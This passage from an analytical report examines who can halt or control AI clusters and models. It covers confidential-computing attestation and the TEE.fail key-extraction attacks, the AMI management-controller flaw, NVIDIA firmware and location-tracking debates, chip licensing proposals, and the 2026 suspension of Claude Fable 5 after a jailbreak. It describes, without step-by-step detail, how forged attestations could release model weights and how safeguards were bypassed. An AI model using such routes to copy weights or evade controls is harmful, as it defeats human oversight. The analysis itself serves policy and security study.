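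That would move control from the person with root to whoever approves the software and edits the key's rules. An engineer who could change those rules on their own could add the fingerprint of an image that allows logins, so the lab would need a second person to approve such changes.

An outside auditor could also hold the key and release it only to software that both sides had inspected. The auditor could then block unapproved versions of the model from loading, but could not direct or halt a version already running. An approved fingerprint does not show that the software is free of flaws or that people are using the model responsibly. On AWS, the attestation comes from AWS's own platform, so the customer still has to trust AWS about the layers beneath the customer's software.

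### Confidential computing on NVIDIA's accelerators

AWS describes Nitro as confidential computing, and AWSInsider (2024) reported that AWS was promoting it as a way to secure generative AI data. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA use the term differently, for chips that protect a customer's data from the company that runs the server. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a virtual machine's memory so that the hypervisor can create, pause or destroy the machine but should not be able to read that memory. Reshetova and Bilbao recommend distrusting everything the host supplies, including the operating system's files, until attestation has confirmed it.

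NVIDIA extended this protection to accelerators with its H100, which Unmitigated Risk says shipped with the feature in 2023. An accelerator receives its work from a program on the server's main processor, so that program needs protection too. The process goes roughly like this:

1. The customer starts a protected virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor, and the processor attests to what it has started.
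2. NVIDIA's driver inside that machine sets up an encrypted connection to the accelerator.
3. The accelerator signs a statement about its identity and firmware, using a key unique to that chip. A certificate from NVIDIA shows that the chip is genuine.
4. The customer checks both attestations and releases the key to the weights.
5. The weights cross to the accelerator in encrypted form, and the accelerator blocks the host from reading the part of its memory that holds them.

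NVIDIA's newer Blackwell accelerators speed up the encryption and extend the protection to groups of linked chips, though they still rely partly on the main processor.

A customer using Nitro has to trust Amazon as a company, but not each of its employees. NVIDIA's system removes the need to trust the cloud company's administrators with the customer's secrets, but the customer must trust the chip makers NVIDIA and either Intel or AMD. If one of these chip makers lost or misused the key behind its certificates, an attacker could make an unprotected machine look protected.

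The chip makers could also revoke a chip's certificate, a power separate from their control over firmware. A customer that required valid attestation would then refuse to load a model onto that chip, although a model already running there would keep running. A chip maker might therefore prevent a restart without having access to the building.

The technology has also had flaws that attackers could exploit through software. Unmitigated Risk's timeline includes CacheWarp, which in 2023 defeated AMD's protection against tampering with data, and HyperTheft, which in 2024 extracted model weights by analysing patterns in encrypted data. In February 2025 Google found a weakness that could let an attacker load malicious low-level code onto AMD processors. When the manufacturer can fix such a flaw, customers often depend on the cluster operator to install the fix, even though the technology is meant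 to protect them from that operator.

### The 2025 physical attacks

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published *TEE.fail*, an attack on servers with confidential computing. The attack required physical access to the server and equipment built from ordinary electronics for less than $1,000. According to Particle News, some versions also required deep changes to the server's software. The researchers reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside the laboratory.

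Researchers extracted secret keys from machines protected by Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, including keys that Intel's processors use for attestation. With the attestation keys, an attacker can forge the signed statements that customers rely on. This also defeated NVIDIA's protection, which depends on the main processor. According to The Hacker News (2025), an attacker could run AI workloads with no protection. If a model operator's rules released its key in response to forged attestations, the weights could go to a machine from which the attacker could copy them.

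Two similar attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, had appeared a few weeks earlier, but they worked only on servers with the older DDR4 memory. TEE.fail was the first to work on the newer DDR5, so replacing old servers with current ones was no longer a defence.

Intel (2025) replied that it still considers physical attacks of this kind outside what its products are designed to resist. AMD gave a similar answer, and SC Media reported that neither company planned a fix. NVIDIA could not repair the processors itself, so its customers also remained exposed. Intel and AMD's position is consistent with what they had promised, but customers may easily have missed the limitation. *TEE.fail* notes that the makers present the technology as secure even against attackers with full control of the machine.

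### Technicians with physical access but no password

At most of the sites described so far, facility staff can halt the servers but cannot read what is on them. TEE.fail weakens the assumption that they cannot read the data. With specialist help and equipment costing far less than a single accelerator, a technician who could open a server and work on it undisturbed might obtain secrets that the cluster operator's own administrators could not see.

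The technician would still need considerable skill and, for the versions of the attack that require changing the server's software, an accomplice with administrator's rights. This is a reason to keep the building's staff and the cluster's administrators separate. A company that employs both, as SpaceX apparently does at Colossus, could combine the two kinds of access without recruiting anyone from outside.

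Attestation does not normally show who has physical access to a server. A machine in a guarded hall and an identical one in an attacker's workshop could produce equally convincing attestations, especially if the attacker had stolen an attestation key. A model operator therefore has to find out separately where its servers are and who may open them. Relevant evidence includes Google's case alarms and locked racks, and the contract terms on remote hands and audits.

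Such measures protect a tenant much better against an individual technician than against the owner of the building, who chooses the guards, controls the cameras and can decide who gets time alone with a server. With Nitro, the owner or its landlord has the same control, and NCC's review did not examine physical security. TEE.fail did not test Nitro, so it is unknown how well Nitro would withstand a comparable attack.

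The risk would be greatest in a place like Abu Dhabi, where a host government could seize the building and keep a server for months. Disabling the keys afterwards would not remove weights already in memory, so a cautious model operator might decide not to release the keys for its most valuable models at such a site, even if attestation verifies the chips.

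## The AMI server flaw and the Nvidia dispute: control through firmware

Oracle and AWS each put their own security chip in customers' servers to stop a customer with root access from using the firmware to keep control of the machine. Most other data-centre owners buy servers from manufacturers, which license much of the lowest-level firmware from a few specialists. In March 2025 a security company revealed a flaw in firmware from AMI, one of those specialists, that let an outsider take over a server without a password. Four months later the Chinese government demanded to know whether NVIDIA had deliberately built a similar capability into its AI chips.

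### What a management controller can do while the server is off

AMI's MegaRAC is firmware for management controllers, which keep running on standby power while the rest of the server is off. A controller has its own processor and memory, and usually its own network port, so an administrator can log in to it remotely even when the server is off.

When a server fails to start, an administrator can read its temperatures and fault records, attach a disk image over the network, set the server to start from that image and switch it on. The server then runs whatever operating system the administrator chose, without anyone in the building touching it. Security software on the old operating system would not detect any of this, because it was not running.

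An administrator who changes the controller's passwords can also stop colleagues from halting or restarting the server remotely. Owners accept the risk because they would otherwise have to send a technician to the rack for every fault.

### A login check that failed

The firmware security company Eclypsium found the flaw, which is publicly listed as CVE-2024-54085. An attacker could bypass the controller's login check and act as its administrator. The Hacker News reported a severity score of 10.0, the highest possible.

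According to SecurityWeek's *Critical AMI BMC Vulnerability Exposes Servers to Disruption, Takeover*, millions of devices contain AMI's controller firmware, including products from Dell, HPE, Lenovo, Huawei and NVIDIA. Eclypsium had confirmed the flaw only in servers from HPE, Asus, ASRock and Lenovo. One of the confirmed models, HPE's Cray XD670, is built for AI work and holds eight NVIDIA accelerators. NIST's record of the vulnerability later listed several NetApp products as well.

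An attacker could secretly install malicious software or alter the firmware, permanently disable parts of the board, or raise the voltage until components failed. Eclypsium also described how an attacker could send commands to every controller on the same management network and make all the servers reboot endlessly. The operator could not stop the reboots, and the outage could last until staff had set up the machines again.

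Opening the breakers would interrupt such a loop, but if the attacker had changed the controllers' firmware, the servers might resume it when the power came back. Permanent damage would take longer to repair. If replacing or reprogramming the parts in each server took a technician an hour, ten technicians working eight-hour days would need twelve and a half days to repair 1,000 servers, even with all the spare parts to hand.

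AMI released a fix on 11 March 2025, and Eclypsium published its findings later that month. At that time, there was no sign that anyone had used the flaw. On 25 June, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of those that attackers are known to exploit. It set a deadline of 16 July for applying the makers' fixes or, where none existed, stopping use of the product. The official record does not identify the attackers or their victims, so there is no public evidence that anyone has used the flaw against an AI cluster.

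The Hacker News lists seven earlier flaws in MegaRAC since December 2022. One, from 2023, was so similar to this one that Eclypsium could not at first tell whether AMI had fixed the old flaw incompletely or made a new error.

### From AMI to the server maker to the owner

AMI could not send its fix straight to the affected machines. The fix had to pass through three companies:

1. AMI corrected its own code. NIST's record treats versions 12.7 and 13.5 as the first safe ones in their series.
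2. Each server maker had to merge the correction into its own edition of the firmware, which also contains settings for that model's fans, sensors and power supplies. It then had to test the result and release it to customers.
3. The owner, or whoever administers the servers, had to install the update and take each machine out of service while doing so.

HPE and Lenovo had finished the second step by the time of the disclosure. But Eclypsium estimated that AMI's position at the top of the supply chain exposed more than a dozen manufacturers. If a manufacturer was slow, owners of its servers could do little except isolate the controllers. A manufacturer that has stopped supporting an old model may never release a fix for it.

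The third step depends on who administers the cluster. At a colocation site, the tenant installs the update without the landlord's involvement. In a cloud, the customer usually cannot reach the controller and must wait for the cloud company. Tenants and cloud companies may both have reasons to delay, since taking servers offline can interrupt a training run that has been going for weeks. The firmware pinning that Oracle offers on its GB200 racks could also postpone an urgent update.

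### Keeping attackers out of the controller

The simplest defence is to put management controllers on a network that only administrators can reach. Eclypsium found more than 1,000 potentially vulnerable MegaRAC controllers exposed directly to the internet, a small number compared with millions of devices. An attacker already inside a company's network could reach many more. If all the controllers share one management network, an attacker who enters it can reach every one, so a careful operator divides the network into sections and blocks traffic between controllers.

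A separate network does not block every route to the flaw. The Hacker News notes that an attacker could also reach it from inside the server, through the internal connection between the operating system and the controller. This matters most where customers rent whole physical servers, because every customer has root access to the operating system. A cloud company has to block that connection or, as Oracle does, rewrite the firmware before the next customer uses the server.

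*Secure boot* protects the firmware itself. When the server starts, the hardware checks the maker's signature and blocks altered firmware. The check must start from a root of trust that an attacker cannot change, such as Oracle's security chip or Google's Titan.

In 2022, AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA announced Caliptra, a shared design for a small block of circuitry that chip makers can build into processors and accelerators. The block starts from code fixed at manufacture, records fingerprints of the firmware that loads afterwards, and can report them in a signed attestation. Because the design is open, outsiders can look for mistakes in it, but they cannot easily confirm that a finished chip matches it.

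Neither secure boot nor Caliptra would have prevented CVE-2024-54085, because the faulty login check was in genuine firmware, which would have passed any signature test. These defences help after a break-in by making it harder for an attacker to leave altered firmware behind. They also need a rule against reinstalling old versions, because a flawed release from 2024 still carries a valid signature in 2026.

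### China's questions about the H20

NVIDIA designed the H20, a less powerful AI chip, for Chinese customers who could not legally buy its best products. China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA on 31 July 2025, shortly after the US government had let the company resume H20 sales. According to China Daily's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), the regulator told NVIDIA to explain the chip's alleged security risks and submit supporting material.

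The regulator gave two grounds, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*. American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and unnamed American AI experts had said that NVIDIA's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were already mature. Neither is evidence about the H20. If anything, the lawmakers' call suggests they thought the chips had no tracking features.

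Tang (2025) reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* that NVIDIA denied the allegation. NVIDIA then published a broader statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which denies that its chips contain any hidden means of control and argues that nobody should build one. China was not satisfied. *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that China received the returning chips coolly and demanded that both NVIDIA and its competitor AMD show that their products were safe.

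NVIDIA could not settle the matter with a statement, because a customer who searches a chip for a hidden switch and finds none still cannot rule one out. A chip contains billions of transistors, and its firmware is mostly closed to outsiders. Chinese officials also had a commercial reason to encourage doubt, since buyers who gave up on the H20 might turn to Huawei.

### What a signing key lets a chip maker change

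NVIDIA has considerable power over its chips even without a secret switch. Some of an accelerator's firmware is stored on its board, and some comes with the *driver*, the software through which the operating system uses the chip. The driver loads this second part into the accelerator at startup. The hardware accepts critical firmware only if NVIDIA has signed it, so a customer with root can choose between NVIDIA's versions but cannot substitute its own.

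The driver has almost unrestricted access to the server. In principle, a new version could slow the chip down, block certain kinds of work or send information to NVIDIA. NVIDIA has openly used this power at least once. In 2021 it sold a gaming chip, the RTX 3060, with a limit built into the driver and firmware that roughly halved its speed at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Weeks later it accidentally released a test driver that removed the limit, and miners installed it.

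That episode shows that a chip maker can restrict one use of a chip without affecting others, and that the restriction depends on which version the customer runs. NVIDIA cannot force new firmware onto a cluster whose operator declines to install it, and it has no connection to a cluster that is cut off from the internet.

| Chip maker's step | Connected cluster | Disconnected cluster |
|---|---|---|
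| Release firmware that limits the chip | Works once the operator installs it | No effect unless somebody carries the update in |
| Withhold security fixes | Chips keep running with known flaws | The same, though attackers have fewer ways in |
| Revoke the chip's certificate | Customers who insist on attestation refuse the chip | No effect until somebody brings in the updated list |
| Refuse to renew a start-up licence (a proposal only) | Chips stop when the licence expires | The same, with no message from outside |

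These are inferences from how signed firmware works. They assume that the chip left the factory without a hidden timer or trigger. Such a mechanism could act even in a disconnected cluster, so disconnecting the machines would not fully reassure a suspicious government.

NVIDIA's influence over an existing cluster is therefore mostly slow. The operator still needs spare parts and repairs, and may need new drivers for new software, but its current chips can keep running a model for years. To halt the model on our 1,000 servers today, NVIDIA would have to ask the people who run them.

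### Locating a chip by its reply time

In contrast to the Chinese complaint, American officials have tended to worry that NVIDIA cannot tell where its chips are. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that smugglers move chips through many companies and countries, and that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces US export controls, lacks the resources to follow them. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing in December 2026 that smugglers were getting computers with its chips into China.

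A remote location check relies on the speed of light. A verification server sends a chip a random number, which the chip signs with its private key and sends back. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives the reply after 4 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 800 km, so the chip is no more than 400 km away. A chip in Shenzhen, some 2,600 km from Singapore, would take at least about 26 milliseconds to reply. Delays such as congestion can make a chip seem further away than it is, but not nearer.

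*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) identifies the private key as the main weakness of remote checks. If somebody extracts it, a computer in Singapore can answer on behalf of a chip in China. Scher and Thiergart think reliable remote checks will probably need chips with better protection against tampering. Inspectors could start visiting data centres and counting the chips at once, but the host has to let them in.

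NVIDIA already has software for part of this job. In December 2025 it announced an optional monitoring service, now called Fleet Intelligence. Customers install a small program on each server, and it sends readings on temperature, power, faults and configuration to NVIDIA. The program can read a server's settings but not change them, and NVIDIA publishes its source code. Tom's Hardware concluded that NVIDIA might discover smuggled chips this way but could not switch them off.

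The service also uses attestation to check whether a chip's firmware is genuine, but only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The H20, the chip at the centre of the Chinese dispute, cannot use this check because it belongs to the older Hopper generation.

On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that *neoclouds* (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence and be able to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system assesses location from server data and communication delays. NVIDIA gave no start date, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which also cites an estimate from the research centre CSET that such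 checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That would be enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but not Singapore from the data centres just across the strait in Johor.

NVIDIA says the service covers more than 100,000 accelerators, less than half the number in Colossus 1 alone. A smuggler would also have no reason to install it, or could delete it from a server before moving the machine. The new rule will therefore work mainly by drawing suspicion to chips that don't report. If a cloud company bought 10,000 chips and only 9,000 report in, an auditor knows which 1,000 to ask about.

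Cloud companies still install the service themselves, but it is no longer really optional, because those that refuse may not get any chips. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, a server supplier with customers in Malaysia, said his company would adopt the service if promising to do so helped customers get approval for chips. In its 2025 statement, NVIDIA had defended software of this kind on the ground that customers controlled it and consented to it.

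### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress may soon require some form of chip tracking. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, with a matching bill in the House. Under the original text, quoted in TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*, the commerce secretary would have 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips. Exporters would have to report signs of trouble, such as disabled tracking, to BIS.

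*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the draft bill prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process or weaken its security, so the bill was not a plan for remote shutdown. It left more intrusive measures, such as slowing chips down, to a later study. It also excluded consumer hardware.

Supporters argue that location checks would allow more exports. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group linked to the Center for AI Safety, says that without these checks BIS has to choose between broad restrictions, which push foreign buyers towards Chinese chips, and generous approvals, which help smugglers. The group suggests in-person audits for sites without an internet connection.

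The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill and a former physicist who has designed chips, says NVIDIA's staff told him privately that they could of course implement tracking. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) relays his account from an interview with MIT Technology Review. The staff put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine.

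Foster wants the bill to pass, so his recollection alone would be weak evidence. But NVIDIA made its own location tool compulsory for some customers less than three weeks after the interview appeared, and the CAIS Action Fund points to working prototypes on the older H100. The technology evidently works when the owner cooperates. It is much less certain how well it would work if the owner tried to falsify the location, and the industry's description of it as "untested" is fair in that case.

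The requirement has also become more flexible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes a draft that would accept facility inspections, company statements or location signals from the chips. If the Commerce Department accepted company statements alone, the law would add little to what honest exporters already do, and smugglers would lie in theirs.

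The bill has moved quickly in the past nine months:

- On 26 March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it, a week after prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting NVIDIA chips to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).
- In July senators planned to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress passes every year.
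- On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed for this, as Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported.
- On 8 December congressional leaders released a negotiated text that includes it.

The remaining steps were the House Rules Committee on 9 December and then final votes in both chambers, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) reported that Bloomberg expected Congress to pass the measures within days. The Act was still not law on 9 December. Once it is, the Commerce Department will have to decide how strict the checks should be.

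Even a perfect location check would miss a Chinese company that rents chips in a permitted country. The AI Overwatch Act, in the same defence bill, addresses such rentals separately. Knowing a chip's location also would not let anyone halt it, so if BIS learned that 1,000 servers had reached Shenzhen, the people there could keep using them.

### Chips that need permission to run

Some proposals would close that gap. In 2025 Foster told Reuters that he planned a bill directing regulators to write rules for tracking chips and for preventing them from starting up without a valid export licence. The Chip Security Act covers only tracking.

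A remote off switch needs a connection, so an operator could defeat it by unplugging a cable. With a start-up licence, the chip's hardware checks for a signed permission and does not work without it. If permissions expire, the licensor can halt even a disconnected cluster by not renewing them. Suppose each of 1,000 servers needs a new licence every 30 days and the expiry dates are evenly spread. If the licensor stopped renewing them, about 33 servers would stop each day, and the last would stop on day 30. The operator could delay this only if it had collected licences in advance or broken the check.

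That would give whoever signs the licences a power that nobody has over most clusters today. At Abilene, for example, none of Crusoe, Oracle and OpenAI could restart the chips without the licensor's continued cooperation, even with electricity, root access and the model's weights.

NVIDIA objects to such a mechanism because it could go wrong. It compares a built-in switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake, and argues that hackers would look for the same control. It cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption chip with built-in access for the US government, in which researchers found serious flaws. It also says that hospitals, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems use its chips.

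CVE-2024-54085 is better evidence for NVIDIA's position than the Clipper Chip is. AMI never meant to give outsiders control of servers, but one error in its code put machines from several makers at risk of the same shutdown a kill switch would perform. A deliberate switch in every accelerator would affect more machines and give governments and criminals more reason to attack it. Repairs could also be slow, judging by the 106 days between AMI's fix and CISA's warning.

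One reply is that a licence system would add to an existing risk instead of creating a new kind. Every server already has a remote off switch, its management controller, and owners accept this and manage the danger with separate networks and signed firmware. NVIDIA also already holds a signing key whose theft would be disastrous. Another reply is that the hospital examples are less persuasive if the rule covers only the chips in large AI data centres, as the draft Chip Security Act did.

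The danger added by a licence system would depend on its design. Unlike an instant command, a refusal that takes effect over 30 days leaves time to correct a mistake or appeal to a court. Requiring several organisations to sign would protect against one stolen key, but would also let any one of them block a renewal.

Scher and Thiergart discuss a more selective mechanism, in which a secure processor sits beside the AI chip inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. Unlike NVIDIA's own software, which still only reads data, the processor could, for instance, control which other chips the AI chip exchanges data with. That might prevent thousands of chips from training a large model together while a smaller group kept answering users' questions. Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and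 fit it to existing chips.

Their report is about agreements between countries such as the United States and China, where choosing a licensor would be hardest. If an American company signed the licences for chips in China, those chips would openly have the kind of outside control that the regulator suspected in the H20. If both governments had to sign, either could halt the other's data centres by withholding its signature.

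## The Claude suspension and Microsoft's cut-off of an Israeli army unit

In June 2026, the US government made two AI models unavailable around the world by sending a letter to Anthropic. It needed no start-up licences to do this. In September 2025, Microsoft had cut off an Israeli military intelligence unit from some of its cloud and AI services. Both companies acted in the top layer, where a supplier decides which accounts may use which service, and nobody opened a breaker or touched a management controller.

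### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, including *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work.

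Researchers at Amazon soon found a *jailbreak*, a way past the safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the concern to senior officials (Nolan, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, 2026). Amazon sells Claude through AWS and could have withdrawn Fable 5 there, but customers could still have bought it from Anthropic or from Amazon's competitors. Only Anthropic, or a government with authority over Anthropic, could withdraw it everywhere.

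Officials reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily for all users, including Americans. The law professor Théodore Christakis relays these press reports in an opinion article, *The Anthropic episode*, and says the process amounted to a 90-minute ultimatum.

At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordering it to deny both models to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Lutnick also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*, which cites Bloomberg. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the company had received only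 verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It complied anyway, disabling both models for all customers that evening.

### The legal basis

Lutnick used an *"is informed" letter*, in which BIS, the export-control agency, privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Such letters are quick to issue. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that they do not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, as S&P Global (2026) reported. He denied that the Commerce Department had acted on a phone call and said the government makes its own assessments of the most advanced models.

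Export rules can apply inside the United States. When an American company releases controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country, known as a *deemed export*. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the letter cited two provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other concerns military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia and China. This second provision is an odd basis for the order because the order also covered Canadians.

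The larger difficulty is whether answering a question counts as releasing a model. A user exchanges text with the model and never sees its weights or source code. BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules, and decided in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology is not a release. It also does not treat sharing a finished program with a foreigner as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The same reasoning ought to exempt a model's answers, though the government could object that a rival can use them to train a copy, a technique called *distillation*.

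Legal opinion was divided. Harvard Law Review calls the order's basis "novel and uncertain", while Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the authority plausible but the facts unclear. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises his wider complaint that the government has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent rules for when to use it. On 23 June, the legal-technology company Legion LegalTech asked a federal court to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). The government lifted the controls a week later, which removed the most urgent reason for a ruling.

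Anthropic disagreed with the order, and the legal argument behind it was weak. But the company had only a few hours, too little time for a court challenge, and defying the order would have exposed it to prosecution. A government can therefore halt a model even if its legal theory might later fail in court.

### Why Anthropic blocked everyone

Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. A company can estimate a user's location from their internet connection, but that would not have satisfied Lutnick's order, which required it to cut off a French student in Boston but not an American on holiday in Paris. Citizenship alone would not have settled every case, because the export rules do not count lawful permanent residents of the United States as foreign. Anthropic would have needed to check passports and immigration papers for a product that it said hundreds of millions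 of people could use.

Business customers were even harder to check. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that many people reach a model indirectly, through a company's internal tools or an automated agent. If 500 employees of an American bank use an assistant built on Claude, Anthropic may see only the bank's account. The bank would have to check each employee and certify the result, and few companies had any system for doing so.

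Anthropic could in theory have kept access open for a small number of verified Americans. But on a Friday evening, when any mistake could lead to criminal charges, blocking everyone was the only safe way to comply.

### How the resellers shut it off

Anthropic does not control every route to its models, because AWS also offers them through Bedrock, a service for renting models from several developers. At 9:26 pm Washington time, about four hours after the letter arrived, AWS posted a notice that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to both models for all users in all regions. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) reproduces the notice. Its wording suggests that AWS controlled access to Bedrock and that Anthropic depended on its cooperation. If AWS had refused, Anthropic would have had to rely on its contract or on the government sending a second letter.

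AWS had launched Fable 5 on Bedrock in Virginia and Stockholm, according to its announcement (Channy, 2026). Customers using the Stockholm site lost the model along with everyone else, even though the letter had gone to a company in San Francisco.

The roles of Microsoft and Google are less well documented. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026) reports that Microsoft's cloud and its programming tool GitHub Copilot lost Fable 5 at the same time as AWS, and that sessions in progress began to fail. Google Cloud must have lost it too, because Anthropic later named it among the services where it still had to restore access.

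### What kept running

Every other Claude model stayed available. AWS told customers they could keep using Opus 4.8 "in full confidence". Until that week, Opus 4.8 had been the best Claude model on general sale. No data centre is known to have lost power or closed, and SpaceX's claimed right to reclaim its computers played no part.

The weights also remained. The order, as Anthropic described it, did not require the company to delete them, and both models returned within a day of the government's permission. The servers that had been running Fable 5 could presumably switch to other Claude models, since Anthropic's own software assigns work to servers.

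The order would have allowed Anthropic's American employees to keep using the two models internally, but it is not known whether they did. Its ban on access by foreign employees had a stronger legal basis than its ban on foreign customers, because some employees work directly with the weights, and sharing weights looks much more like releasing a technology.

### How access returned

On 26 June, two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick sent another allowing Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations on an attached list, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter, in which Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". These terms were far easier to follow than the original order because Anthropic could recognise approved organisations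 by their accounts and no longer had to know each person's nationality.

The controls on both models ended on the evening of Tuesday 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) found it working on AWS that day too. Google's and Microsoft's customers got it back soon afterwards, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The technical restart therefore took about a day, and negotiation took up nearly all of the rest of the suspension.

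Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocked harmless programming requests more often, and these now went to Opus 4.8 instead. The company promised the government earlier access to future models for testing, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. Lutnick announced that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

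The terms no longer covered nationality, the subject of the original order. Fable 5 became available again to users worldwide, and Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that it was unclear what, if anything, Anthropic had changed to keep foreigners out.

Anthropic maintains that the jailbreak was never dangerous. When it repeated the tests, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but Christakis cites a *New York Times* report that some of the officials involved also came to regard the document that caused the alarm as misleading.

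The government kept the power to do this again. Kessler told the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary procedure for testing models before release. By then, OpenAI had limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved customers at the government's request. A credible threat to send a letter may be enough to stop or delay a release.

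### A "kill switch" for Europe?

European politicians took the suspension as proof that Washington could switch off their technology. The French MP Philippe Latombe called it a clear case of a "kill switch". Édouard Philippe, a former prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that others can unplug infrastructure they control. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the EU relies on suppliers outside the bloc for more than 80% of its technology and 70% of its cloud computing, which explains the alarm.

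Christakis argues that this misreads the episode. If the reports are right, the government wanted the model withdrawn for everyone and used export controls because they were the strongest tool immediately available. Export law distinguishes between Americans and foreigners, so the order did too. Christakis could find no equally quick way to forbid Americans from using an American model at home, and notes that in the 1990s the United States likewise restricted exports of strong encryption but not its domestic use. Americans lost Fable 5 at the same moment as Europeans, which would be strange if the order had been aimed at Europe.

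He doesn't defend the order. He considers a nationality test a poor security filter, because it excludes a British engineer protecting a hospital but not an American criminal. He also criticises the secrecy and the lack of notice to allies, and accepts that the administration may have been punishing Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" in February, after it refused to supply a model without safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

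The way the suspension ended mostly supports him. A government that wanted to keep Fable 5 from Europeans would hardly have let them regain access on the same day as Americans. The handling of Mythos 5 fits his argument less well. Anthropic described the organisations approved on 26 June as American, and four days later it was still negotiating access for its international partners. The delay could reflect caution as easily as hostility, but it meant that American defenders briefly had the stronger model while allied ones waited.

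Christakis and his opponents also disagree less than it seems, because he is writing about the government's aim, while many of the politicians were worried about its power. He accepts that a single government's decision took the model away from the whole world at short notice. A hospital in Lyon would have lost access whether or not the US government had France in mind.

More data centres alone would do little about this. The European Commission had proposed in early June to triple the EU's capacity over five to seven years, but Fable 5 was already available from servers in Stockholm when access to it stopped. To keep a model running against Washington's wishes, Europeans would need a copy of the weights and an operator that did not have to obey the US government. They could get both with a model from a European developer such as Mistral, or with one whose weights anyone can download. Both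 Nolan and Christakis quote politicians who looked to Mistral, though its models were behind the best American ones.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

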